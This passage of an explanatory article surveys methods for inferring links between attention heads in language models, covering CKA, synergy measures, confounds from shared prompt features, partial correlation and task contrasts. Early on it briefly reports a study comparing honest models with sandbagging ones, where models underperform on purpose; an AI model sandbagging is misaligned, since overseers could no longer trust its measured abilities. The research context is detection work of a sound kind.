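Unlike canonical correlation, CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose two heads each vary in two independent directions, with variance 9 in one and 1 in the other. If they share only the large direction, CKA is 0.99. If they share only the small one, CKA is 0.01. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0 in both cases. CKA is thus less likely to link two heads because of a minor detail in their activity, but it can miss a link when a later head reads only a small part of an earlier head's output. This is plausible because one head's output to the residual stream can serve several later heads at once.

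Chance also inflates CKA. If two unrelated heads produce only noise of equal strength in $d$ dimensions, their average CKA over $n$ prompts is about $d/(n + d + 1)$, or 0.24 for 128 dimensions and 400 prompts. Real heads rarely vary equally in all dimensions, so their inflation is probably smaller, and shuffling can measure it.

Huang and colleagues chose canonical correlation because it resembles the correlations used in brain research, and they do not claim that it is better than CKA in general. To check how much the choice matters, Niyigaba and colleagues repeated their comparison of honest and sandbagging models with linear CKA, and also with SVCCA after replacing the readouts by ranks and mapping these onto a Gaussian curve. Their main result, that links within communities across the whole graph were weaker during sandbagging, held for all three measures in all four models, but the most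 affected heads differed between measures.

### Redundant and synergistic information

Correlation measures how much two heads have in common. Heads can also work together by contributing different information that is useful only in combination. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and $Y$ depends on both. The table shows how many bits of information they give about $Y$.

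| Rule for $Y$ | From $X_1$ alone | From $X_2$ alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ always agree, and $Y$ copies them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $Y$ is 1 if exactly one of two independent flips is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $Y$ is 1 if both of two independent flips are 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The information in the first row is redundant because either flip alone is enough to determine $Y$. In the second row it is synergistic because one flip is useless without the other. These two flips are uncorrelated, so a correlation graph would show no link between them even though $Y$ depends on both.

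Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, splits the joint information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

The information from $X_1$ alone is $\mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1$, and from $X_2$ alone it is $\mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_2$. Together with the equation for the joint information, this gives three equations with four unknowns, so researchers need an extra rule to fix one of the parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common rule called minimum mutual information. It sets the redundancy to the information from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, whichever is smaller.

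For the third row, this rule gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas point out that it gives redundancy even though the flips are independent. They also work through a stricter definition, under which synergy is the most one can reveal about $Y$ without revealing anything about either flip. This definition gives only 0.31 bits of synergy for the same row. The measured synergy between two heads therefore depends on the definition, and Riedl and Rosas recommend checking results with a second one.

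### Synergy in the middle layers

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied this approach to attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They also studied DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, where they compared experts (subnetworks that the model switches on for some tokens) instead of heads. The prompts covered six kinds of task: correcting grammar, identifying parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, imaginative writing and social situations.

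For two heads with output lengths $a_t$ and $b_t$ at token $t$ of a 100-token response, they started from the information that the current lengths give about the next ones:

$$I(a_t, b_t;\; a_{t+1}, b_{t+1})$$

A version of the decomposition for time series splits this information into 16 parts, according to whether it is redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic at token $t$, and which of these four it is at token $t+1$. The researchers measured synergy by the part that is synergistic at both tokens, and redundancy by the part that is redundant at both. They averaged each measure over tokens and prompts, then over all the pairs that include a given head. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other.

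In all the models, heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core and compare them to the human brain, where earlier work found more synergy in regions for complex thought than in regions for sensation and movement.

They also built two head graphs per model, one with synergy as the link weight and one with redundancy. The redundancy graph had higher modularity, meaning its links fell more clearly into separate groups. The synergy graph had higher global efficiency, a measure of how few steps separate one head from another. Redundancy is close to what an ordinary correlation measures, so the clearest communities in a correlation graph may be heads that carry the same information. Heads that combine different information may be spread across several communities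 or linked to most of the model.

The pattern appears to come from training. In Pythia-1B, a model with published snapshots from throughout its training, the earliest snapshots showed no pattern by layer, and the synergistic core in the middle layers emerged gradually. This is good evidence that neither the architecture alone nor the estimation method produces the core. But each snapshot presumably generated its own responses, so some of the change may come from the text rather than the heads.

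To test whether the core matters, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic. They measured how much the model's next-token predictions differed from the intact model's on the same text. The predictions changed more than when they switched heads off in random order. They also added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads and tested the model on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

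The core also responded differently to further training. The researchers trained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at a time, with five runs per choice of heads. Reinforcement learning of the most synergistic half gave significantly better MATH results than that of a random half or the most redundant half. The choice of heads made no significant difference in supervised training on worked solutions.

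These experiments show that the ranking picks out important heads, but they are weaker evidence that synergy makes those heads important. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so damaging any middle-layer heads might have had a similar effect. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would have tested this.

### What averages over pairs and output lengths leave out

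A head's score is an average over all its partners, so it gives little information about which heads work together. Suppose one head in a 1,000-head model has a synergy of 1 with four partners and 0 with the rest, for an average of 0.004. A head with a synergy of 0.01 with every other head averages 0.01 and ranks higher, although the first head looks much more like part of a module. Subtracting the ranks loses more information, because a head ranked 10th for both synergy and redundancy gets the same score as a head ranked 900th for both.

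Even the full table of pairs can miss cooperation among three or more heads. For example, if a result is 1 exactly when an odd number of three independent, fair coin flips are 1, any two flips give no information about the result, but all three determine it. Riedl and Rosas state this limitation and describe the study's findings as being about the density of pairwise synergy. A complete decomposition isn't realistic for a whole model, because the number of parts grows so fast that the calculation becomes intractable with six or more heads.

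Using output lengths also limits the result, because the decomposition measures how well two heads' output lengths predict the same two lengths one token later, which may have little to do with the content the heads move. Two heads that supply different facts for an answer show no synergy if their outputs have constant length. Two lengths can also jointly predict the next two because the text has a regular pattern, such as a numbered list. A high score alone therefore does not show that two heads integrate information for the task. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about "task-relevant outcomes", and the next output lengths are at best an indirect proxy for such outcomes.

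Synergy is also hard to estimate. It is what remains after subtracting several estimated quantities from another, so their errors accumulate. Riedl and Rosas warn that the usual estimates of mutual information are too high in small samples, which inflates synergy. They recommend comparing the result with data from time series shuffled in whole blocks, so that neighbouring tokens stay together. They also recommend trying more than one time step, whereas Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues define synergy only from one token to the next. It is also unclear which rule the original study used for redundancy. The study gives Williams and Beer's rule, which takes the smaller amount of information separately for each possible outcome and averages the results, but Riedl and Rosas write that it used minimum mutual information.

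Riedl and Rosas nevertheless accept the study's main conclusions and call the core causally necessary for tasks that require integration. Rosas is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They are more cautious in their guidelines, where they warn that synergy in recorded activity does not show that the underlying mechanism combines the heads, and that causal claims need interventions.

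They also suggest making the exact decomposition practical by first sorting the heads into a handful of functional modules and then measuring synergy between the modules. The communities in a correlation graph could serve as these modules. The synergy between them would then show cooperation that the correlations had missed, provided that the communities reflect more than a shared response to the prompts.

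## How shared input features make unconnected heads look coupled

If long prompts raise the readouts of two heads, the readouts will correlate even if neither head affects the other. The resulting link is hard to remove from a head graph because a common driver, such as prompt length, can produce exactly the same correlations as a real causal connection.

### The correlation that a common driver produces

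Suppose a prompt feature $f$, scaled to mean zero and variance one, shifts the readouts of two heads:

$$x = a f + e_x, \qquad y = b f + e_y$$

The loadings $a$ and $b$ give the size of each shift. The remainders $e_x$ and $e_y$ contain everything else that affects each head, and we assume they are unrelated to $f$ and to each other. If we multiply $x$ by $y$ and average over prompts, every term with a remainder in it averages to zero, which leaves $ab$. When both readouts have variance one, this average is their correlation. With several unrelated features, the products add up:

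$$r = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

Two heads that don't affect each other still correlate at 0.36 if each has a standardized loading of 0.6 on prompt length and they share no other influences. Testing more prompts makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the correlation. If the heads also load on a second feature, uncorrelated with prompt length, at 0.6 and -0.6, the two effects cancel and the correlation is zero, even though the heads share two input features.

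### An example with six heads

In a hypothetical example, six heads, A to F, have readouts that each have variance one on a set of task prompts. Every head loads 0.6 on prompt length. A, B and C also load 0.6 on a task feature unrelated to length, such as whether a name is repeated. The rest of each head's variance is unique to that head.

| Pair | Raw correlation | Length removed | Length and task feature removed |
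|---|---|---|---|
| Two of A, B, C | 0.72 | 0.5625 | 0 |
| One of A, B, C and one of D, E, F | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Two of D, E, F | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

Removing length means subtracting $0.6$ times the length from each readout. This leaves each head with a variance of 0.64. A and B still share 0.36 through the task feature, so their correlation becomes $0.36/0.64 = 0.5625$. The result is a partial correlation, and a general formula gives it directly from the ordinary correlations:

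$$r_{xy \cdot f} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xf}\, r_{yf}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xf}^2)(1 - r_{yf}^2)}}$$

Keeping only the strongest links, as Huang and colleagues do, would solve the problem here, because length adds the same 0.36 to every pair's correlation and the top three links are still those among A, B and C. But shared input features rarely affect all heads equally. If D, E and F load 0.9 on length instead of 0.6, they correlate with each other at 0.81, and the three strongest links wrongly connect them instead of A, B and C.

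Even the 0.5625 may mean only that three heads detect the same task feature. To see why, rescale the readouts to variance one after removing length, and consider a different mechanism in which A affects B, and both affect C:

$$B = 0.5625\,A + \text{noise}, \qquad C = 0.36\,A + 0.36\,B + \text{noise}$$

All three correlations are again exactly 0.5625. If the readouts are Gaussian, no amount of recorded data can distinguish these coupled heads from three separate detectors. Real models contain both arrangements. In GPT-2 small, duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10 both detect a repeated name, but neither can affect the other because they are in the same layer.

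### Why repeating a prompt does not help

Neuroscientists can partly avoid this problem by presenting the same stimulus many times. A brain's response differs from trial to trial, so the covariance of two neurons splits into two parts. Writing $\bar{x}(p)$ and $\bar{y}(p)$ for the neurons' average responses to stimulus $p$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\bar{x}(p), \bar{y}(p)\big) + \mathrm{E}_p\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x, y \mid p)\big]$$

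The first term contains the effects of shared stimuli. The second measures whether the neurons fluctuate together while the stimulus stays the same. Neuroscientists call the corresponding correlations noise correlations. The stimulus can't explain them, but they don't prove that the neurons are connected, because an unrecorded third neuron could drive both.

Dunn, Mørreaunet and Roudi (2014) made a similar correction in *Correlations and functional connections in a population of grid cells*. Grid cells fire when an animal is at any of several regularly spaced places, so two cells with overlapping places fire together simply because the animal is there. After accounting for this overlap, the researchers still found that cells with similar firing patterns were more strongly correlated than cells with dissimilar ones, which they took as evidence that the cells form a connected local network.

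In a trained transformer, the second term is zero because the model is deterministic and all variation comes from the prompts. In a real model, even the "noise" in the six-head example would be responses to other features of the text. Random sampling makes runs differ only by changing the text that the heads read.

### Modules that come from the input

Shared input can produce communities of heads even in an untrained network. Suppose the readouts of two heads in the same layer are weighted sums of the residual stream, $u \cdot x$ and $v \cdot x$. If the stream varies equally in all directions, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$, so heads with similar weights end up in the same community. If the stream varies much more in one direction than in the others, even heads with perpendicular weights can correlate. For example, with variances of 9 and 1 in two directions,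 the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ give a correlation of $(9 - 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8$.

In *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023) observed this effect in small recurrent networks. They found correlation modules before training, when the weights were still random, and traced these modules to the weights from the input neurons. When they sent random noise through these weights, the similarity of two neurons' input weights predicted the neurons' correlation almost perfectly ($r = 0.99$).

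They then trained a network to judge which of two noisy stimuli had the higher average. Neurons with more similar input weights still tended to have more correlated activity, but the correlation between the two measures was only 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The researchers also looked at the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. Places in the cortex that received more similar projections from the thalamus tended to have more correlated activity; the correlation was 0.5 in mice and 0.26 in humans. Shared input therefore explains some, but far from all, of the modular structure in these systems.

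A module can have a function even if it originates in the input. When Tanner and colleagues cut one module's connections to the output neurons, accuracy fell to nearly zero on trials where the first stimulus was the right answer and did not change on the others. Cutting another module's connections produced the opposite pattern. In 100 trained networks, they also damaged connections within groups defined by input weights alone, and again each group mattered mainly for one stimulus.

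In language models, the most obvious token-level influence that heads share is the vocabulary. In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (March 2026), Kerce clustered token predictions by their raw activations in a six-layer transformer. One cluster contained mostly punctuation, another function words and another verbs. Kerce didn't cluster heads, so this doesn't show that head communities follow word types. But if word type accounts for much of the variation in the activations that heads read, it will probably make many heads correlate.

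Kerce then described each prediction by features meant to ignore the word itself, such as how sharply each head attends and the layer at which the prediction settles. The resulting clusters matched the raw ones little better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.008 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). This shows that the two groupings differ, but not that the new one captures the model's computation.

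Researchers can estimate how much correlation arises without coupling by measuring it between heads that cannot affect each other. *Convergent Learning* (2015) correlates units in one image network with units in another on the same inputs. The networks are separate, so any correlation beyond chance must come from the input. Researchers could do the same with the heads of two separately trained language models. If heads within a model are no more strongly correlated than heads in different models, shared input is enough to explain their correlation.

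Correlations between heads in the same layer give a similar baseline within one model, at least on fixed text. This baseline is probably too high for heads in distant layers, because heads in one layer all read the same residual stream. A high baseline between models is also hard to interpret, because both models may have learned the same module. But networks can look alike without having learned anything. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a demonstration where two random networks scored as more similar than two networks trained on the same task, because in both random networks similar inputs produced similar activations.

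### Matching prompts and regressing out known features

The simplest remedy is to hold the shared feature constant. If every prompt has 40 tokens, length cannot make heads correlate, and the six-head example gives 0.5625 and 0 without statistical correction. This works only for features the researcher thinks to match. Prompts with equal token counts may still differ in topic or word frequency, and results from 40-token prompts may not hold for longer ones. Task contrasts also rely on matching, since they compare prompts that require a computation with similar prompts that do not.

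When prompts must differ, the researcher can fit each head's readout to the recorded features and correlate what is left:

$$x_p = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{length}_p + \beta_2 \cdot \text{word frequency}_p + \dots + \text{residual}_p$$

Huang et al. and Niyigaba et al. subtract each head's overall average, but this does not remove the effect of input length, because length still varies from input to input.

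As noted earlier, a head that spreads its attention evenly over $k$ tokens can produce an output vector whose length is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. For prompt lengths spread evenly between 4 and 100 tokens, a straight line captures only 72% of the variance of $1/\sqrt{k}$, so a linear correction leaves more than a quarter of the effect of prompt length, which keeps the heads correlated. Sorting prompts into narrow length bands and subtracting each head's average within each band would remove much more of it.

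Brain imaging provides good evidence for this point. If an experimenter presents a picture and a sound at the same moment, the visual and auditory areas both become more active, and their signals correlate whether or not the areas interact. Cole, Ito and colleagues (2019), in *Task activations produce spurious but systematic inflation of task functional connectivity estimates*, tested how serious this is. They began with two random series that had a correlation of −0.10 and raised both during two task blocks. The correlation over the whole recording rose to 0.79, but within the task blocks it was still only −0.07. (The paper describes a rise of one standard deviation, which could bring the correlation only to about 0.1, so the simulated noise was presumably about a quarter as large as stated.)

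They next simulated 300 brain regions, 100 of which had no connections to the other 200, and stimulated regions in both groups. They then counted how many unconnected pairs of regions showed a significant rise in correlation from rest to task. By chance, 1% of these pairs should pass their significance threshold.

| Simulated signal and correction | False links |
|---|---|
| Neural activity, no correction | 1.99% |
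| Brain scan, no correction | 42.58% |
| Brain scan, removing a response of a standard shape | 20.34% |
| Brain scan, removing each region's own average response | 0.94% |

A correction that assumed the wrong shape removed about half of the false links, while a flexible one removed nearly all the excess. In the simulation, Cole and colleagues also found no sign that the flexible correction hid true links. In scans of 100 people doing seven tasks, 7.22% of links strengthened significantly from rest to task without a correction, and 2.49% did with the flexible one. The true connections in real brains are unknown, so some of the lost links could have been genuine.

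The size of these effects may not carry over to attention heads. Most of the false links in the simulation came from the slow response of blood flow, which spreads the signal from brain activity over several seconds, and heads have no such delay. But the lesson about flexible corrections should apply to any driver with a nonlinear effect.

If the prompts come from several templates, the researcher can subtract each head's average for the template. This removes everything that is constant within a template, including features the researcher hasn't identified. If the correlations are computed across tokens, subtracting each head's average for each word would similarly reduce the influence of vocabulary. But if each template belongs to a different task, the correction also removes the signal from any module that switches on for a whole task. The remaining variation may also be tiny, and an ordinary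 correlation would hide this because it rescales every head's variation to the same size.

Measures such as CKA need a different correction because they compare tables showing how similar each head's activations are across pairs of prompts. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) regresses each network's table on a table of similarities between the inputs and compares the residuals. The corrected scores agreed better with other signs of similarity between networks, such as how closely related their training domains were. The correction helped more in shallow layers than in deep ones, possibly because deep layers combine input features in ways that subtraction can't undo. Replacing the input table with the previous layer's table helped in deep layers, but it discards the information from all earlier layers. For heads, this could easily remove the signals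 that one head passes to another.

### Removing too much

Regressing out a feature is safe only if the module's function does not depend on it. Suppose head A measures the task feature exactly and sends it to heads B and C, which each load 0.8 on A's output. A then correlates at 0.8 with each of them, and B and C correlate at 0.64 with each other. The three heads are causally connected and form a real module. But once the researcher regresses out the task feature, A has no variation left, and the correlation between B and C falls to zero. The module no longer shows up in the data because the researcher removed the feature it passes on.

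The same can happen by accident when features are related. If the task feature and prompt length correlate at 0.5, removing length also removes a quarter of the variance of the task feature. For a module that tracks position or counts items, length may be part of the task. Researchers should therefore decide which features are a nuisance before looking at the graph, and report the correlations with and without each correction. A link that disappears when one feature is removed may have been false, or the feature may be the information that passes between the two heads.

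### Conditioning on the other heads

Researchers cannot list every feature of a text. An alternative is to use the other heads as stand-ins for the missing features and calculate the partial correlation of two heads given all the rest. If $\Theta$ is the inverse of the heads' correlation matrix, the partial correlation between heads $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij \cdot \text{rest}} = -\frac{\Theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Theta_{ii}\, \Theta_{jj}}}$$

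Partial correlation also reduces indirect links. If A affects B and B affects C, ordinary correlation links A to C, but that link disappears when B is held constant, provided the relations are linear.

In the six-head example, the method works only partly unless length is among the variables:

| Pair | Given the other four heads | Given the other four heads and length |
|---|---|---|
| Two of A, B, C | 0.39 | 0.36 |
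| One of A, B, C and one of D, E, F | 0.06 | 0 |
| Two of D, E, F | 0.19 | 0 |

The other heads are imperfect measures of length, so some of its effect remains. D, E and F are now more strongly linked to each other than to A, B and C, so a grouping algorithm could return them as a second community, although length is all they have in common. *Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Independence Graphs Improves Functional Connectivity Estimates* describes the same problem in brain data when a region that drives others is missing from the analysis. It is therefore sensible to include the recorded prompt features as extra variables, as in the last column.

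Partial correlation also weakens the links in large groups of similar heads. If $m$ heads all correlate with each other at $\rho$, the partial correlation between two of them given the rest of the group is

$$\frac{\rho}{1 + (m - 2)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.72$, the partial correlation between two heads is 0.42 in a group of three, 0.11 in a group of ten and 0.05 in a group of twenty. It shrinks because the other heads in a larger group already predict most of what any two share. A method that removes what heads share with their peers may therefore erase the groups it is supposed to find. This is a realistic concern, because *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear formula can accurately predict a head's activations from a few other heads. The paper analyzes about 30,000 token samples from each of three models with 7 to 10 billion parameters.

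Partial correlation estimates are also noisy. For $n$ independent prompts and $k$ conditioning variables, the standard error of a partial correlation on Fisher's scale is about $1/\sqrt{n - k - 3}$. With 200 prompts and GPT-2 small's 144 heads, $k$ is 142 and the standard error is 0.13, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary correlation. For a model with 1,024 heads, 400 prompts aren't enough to calculate the inverse matrix.

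The graphical lasso reduces this noise by assuming that most pairs have no direct link. From the measured correlation matrix $S$, it chooses the $\Theta$ that maximises

$$\log \det \Theta - \mathrm{tr}(S\Theta) - \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} |\Theta_{ij}|$$

The first two terms measure how well the model fits the data. The third is a penalty that pushes weak links to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer links. The method works even with more heads than prompts. *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* reports that unpenalised partial correlations are much less reliable than ordinary ones in brain research, a weakness that penalties of this kind are meant to address. But the penalty cannot correct for a driver that is missing from the data. When several heads are nearly interchangeable, it may also keep a link to one of them and drop the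 others, and a new sample of prompts could change which link it keeps.

Conditioning can also create links where there were none. Suppose heads G and H are independent and a later head J adds up their outputs:

$$J = G + H + \text{noise}$$

Let G, H and the noise each have variance one. G and H have a correlation of zero, but each correlates with J at $1/\sqrt{3}$. The partial correlation between G and H given J is therefore

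$$\frac{0 - \tfrac{1}{3}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{3}} = -0.5$$

Among prompts with the same value of J, a high G usually comes with a low H, because the two add up to roughly the same total. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging* lists it among the drawbacks of partial correlation. Taking absolute values would turn the −0.5 into one of the strongest links in the graph.

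Brain researchers have tried to catch such errors by combining methods. *Distributed network flows generate localized category selectivity in human visual cortex* uses combinedFC, which combines ordinary correlation, partial correlation and multiple regression. Requiring a link to appear in both ordinary and partial correlation would reject the link between G and H, since their ordinary correlation is zero. This check is weaker for attention heads because shared text gives many pairs some ordinary correlation.

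Layer order is more useful. All recorded heads in J's position are in later layers than G and H, so a researcher can avoid the paradox by conditioning only on heads in earlier layers than both members of a pair. The researcher can choose whether to also condition on heads between the two layers. These heads may carry the earlier head's influence to the later one, so conditioning on them removes any such indirect coupling along with the effect of any shared drivers their activations reflect.

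### Why recording every head is not enough

Recording every unit, which researchers can do in language models but not in brains, does not necessarily solve the problem. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, tested sophisticated inference algorithms on simulated neurons with known connections. Even with unlimited data from every cell, the algorithms tended to infer connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected, because their assumptions did not match the network's dynamics. The researchers kept the pattern of connections fixed and varied its strength, and the false connections appeared when the real ones were strong (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, 2020).

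A transformer processing fixed text has no such feedback loops, so the bias may be smaller. But the mismatch certainly exists, because partial correlation assumes linear relations and attention weights come from a softmax, which is nonlinear.

Unrecorded drivers cause a further bias when researchers estimate coupling and responses to the input in one model. Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, write the activity of neuron $i$ as

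$$y_i = \mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{y}_{\text{others}} + \mathbf{b} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{l} \cdot \mathbf{z} + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the coupling to other recorded neurons, $\mathbf{b}$ is the response to known stimuli $\mathbf{x}$, and $\mathbf{l}$ is the response to unobserved influences $\mathbf{z}$. For attention heads, $\mathbf{x}$ would be the recorded features of the prompt and $\mathbf{z}$ would be everything the researcher did not record.

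Suppose $\mathbf{z}$ is left out, and two uncoupled heads each load 0.5 on a known feature and 0.6 on an unknown one, with a noise variance of 0.64. Regressing the first head on the second head and the known feature gives a coupling of 0.36 instead of 0, and a response to the known feature of 0.32 instead of 0.5. The regression wrongly attributes part of both features' effects to the second head.

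Sachdeva and colleagues found this pattern in recordings from the visual cortex, auditory cortex and hippocampus, where common methods typically overestimated coupling and underestimated the response to stimuli. Adding a term for unobserved influences did not fix the problem alone, because different combinations of coupling and shared influence can fit the same data. Favoring models with few connections was not enough alone either. The errors shrank when the researchers first accurately identified which connections and responses were absent. For attention heads, some absent connections are known from the architecture, since a head cannot affect another head in the same or an earlier layer when the text is fixed.

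### Adding variation that does not come from the text

A more direct remedy is to create variation that no prompt feature can explain. Das and Fiete suggest suppressing a network's activity to push it far from its usual state, and an earlier version of their study, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, also proposes injecting strong noise. They expect that, with enough such data, even simple correlations would recover connections better than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity.

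In a transformer, the researcher runs the model on a prompt and records all heads, then runs it again on the same prompt with a small vector added to head A's output. Determinism, which made ordinary correlations hard to interpret, helps here because any change in a later head must come from the added vector, apart from rounding errors. A single pair of runs can therefore show an effect on that prompt, and repeating this over many prompts shows whether the effect is general.

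The direction of the vector matters. If a later head reads only one of 128 directions in A's output, a random vector will typically have only about 9% of the effect of an equally long vector in that direction. The difference between A's outputs on two real prompts is probably a better choice, because it keeps the change within the range that later heads normally receive. Very large changes may push the model into states that never occur on real text, where its response is weak evidence of how it normally works.

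Adding independent noise to all heads at once saves time, but it can again make unconnected heads look coupled. If head A affects both B and C, noise added to A changes both, so B and C correlate even if they are not coupled. Correlating each head's readout with the noise added to other heads, rather than with their readouts, avoids this problem.

Perturbing one head can show that it affects another, directly or through the MLPs and heads between them. Testing whether that effect matters for the task requires ablation or a similar method. Perturbation also finds no link between two heads in the same layer that detect the same feature and add their results together, though they may belong to the same functional module.

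## Comparing task prompts with control prompts

In a task contrast, the researcher makes the same measurement on prompts that require a computation and on matched control prompts that don't, and attributes the difference to the computation. If two heads correlate only because both respond to prompt length, they should correlate on both sets of prompts. Influences that are equal in both conditions should cancel, including features that nobody recorded, but they don't always cancel if the researcher compares correlations.

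### The six-head example with a control condition

On task prompts, all six heads load 0.6 on prompt length, heads A, B and C also load 0.6 on a task feature, and every readout has variance one. Suppose the control prompts have the same spread of lengths and each head has the same noise, but the task feature is absent. If the feature is a repeated name, for instance, no control prompt repeats a name.

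Without the task feature, A's variance falls from 1 to 0.64. The covariance of A and B falls from 0.72 to 0.36, so their correlation becomes $0.36/0.64 = 0.5625$. A and D share only length, so their covariance stays at 0.36, but their correlation rises to $0.36/\sqrt{0.64 \times 1} = 0.45$.

| Pair | Correlation, task | Correlation, control | Covariance, task | Covariance, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
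| Two of A, B, C | 0.72 | 0.5625 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| One of A, B, C and one of D, E, F | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Two of D, E, F | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The correlations suggest that the task strengthens three links. Its apparent weakening of nine others is an artifact, since the A–D correlation rises in the control condition only because A's variance shrinks.

The covariances give the right answer here. The covariance between A and B differs by 0.36 between conditions, which is exactly the product of the two heads' loadings on the task feature, and the other pairs' covariances don't differ at all. But covariances depend on scale. If the control prompts doubled A's readout and changed nothing else, all of A's covariances with other heads would double while its correlations stayed the same. So it is best to report both covariances and correlations, along with each head's variance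 in each condition.

Removing length within each condition also solves the problem in this example. The correlation between A and B is then 0.5625 on task prompts and 0 on control prompts, and the correlation between A and D is 0 on both.

The contrast can't show whether A, B and C affect each other. If they are three separate detectors of repeated names, the repeated names drive all three and are present only in the task condition. The contrast removes the drivers that both conditions share, but not this one.

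### Choosing the control prompts

A transformer has the same activations whenever it processes the same text, so a control prompt has to differ from its task prompt. The comparison reflects every difference between the two prompts, so different controls rule out different explanations.

A paraphrase keeps the task but changes the wording, so comparing it with the original prompt shows how much the head graph changes when the computation presumably stays the same. A task effect should be clearly larger than this change. Several paraphrases are better than one because they also show how much the change varies.

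A stricter control prompt has the same content as the task prompt but doesn't ask the model to do the task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tell a model whether a small diagram has an arrow from X to Y, from Y to Z, and from X to Z. One instruction asks whether the path from X through Y to Z exists, and the other asks whether the direct arrow from X to Z exists. Only the instruction differs between the two prompts, since the facts and the possible answers are the same. For their main comparison, they use diagrams for which the two questions have opposite answers.

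Mohapatra and Bassett shifted one head's output and measured the response later in the model, rather than correlating heads. They tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the smallest, Falcon-H1-1.5B, shifting an early head by one standard deviation moved a later head by 0.011 standard deviations under the path question and 0.024 under the arrow question. The same early head's effect on another head went from −0.0145 to 0.001. This is good evidence that the influence of one head on another can depend on the task, so comparing tasks can reveal real differences. But they looked for heads that contributed measurably to the answer, and most pairs of heads may not behave this way.

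They also changed the task without changing the prompt's text. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they took two instructions that each ask about a single fact and calculated the average difference between the model's early activations under the two. They then added this difference to the activations while the written instruction still asked about fact 1. The model switched to answering about fact 2, and later heads changed which fact they responded to. Such an edit would be an attractive control for a correlation study because the text is identical in both conditions. The added vector is also the same for every prompt, so it can shift the heads' average activations but does not itself add variation that could make the heads correlate.

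Task and control prompts should also match in length, template and answer options, and in their last token if the researcher reads activity there. For path patching, Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, which are a good model because they keep the template but don't repeat a name.

Control prompts need to match the task prompts in how much their lengths vary, as well as in average length. In the six-head example, if the control prompts have the right average length but vary only half as much, the correlation between heads D and E falls from 0.36 to 0.12. This looks like an effect of the task, even though neither head is involved in the task.

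Using a different task of equal difficulty as a control helps separate heads that serve one computation from heads that respond to any hard question. The researcher can judge difficulty by the model's accuracy and by how far the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's. In Mohapatra and Bassett's experiment, the path question depends on two facts and the arrow question on one, so difficulty might explain some of the difference. Their two single-fact questions are more closely matched to each other.

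### Changes in mean activity

A task can change how active two heads are on average, how closely their activity varies together, or both. FSL's *Psychophysiological interaction (PPI)*, a guide for users of the FSL brain-imaging software, illustrates this with people who either steer through a virtual maze or travel through it passively. Suppose the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex are both more active during steering. The two regions may be exchanging information, or steering may need spatial memory and planning separately, and average activity would be the same in both cases. If their activity also varies together more closely during steering than during passive travel, that favours an exchange.

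In *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023) applied such a task design to a language model early on, but looked only at averages. They borrowed the on-off block design of early brain imaging, which alternates periods with and without a stimulus. They gave Galactica-125M, a small model from Meta, 11 "off" prompts on miscellaneous topics, alternating with 10 "on" prompts on one subject, such as pathology or archaeology. The model wrote up to ten tokens for each prompt. For every token, they saved 259,744 values from the model's layers, and they fitted each value separately to a variable that was 0 in "off" blocks and 1 in "on" blocks. They counted a value as active if its fit passed a very strict significance threshold.

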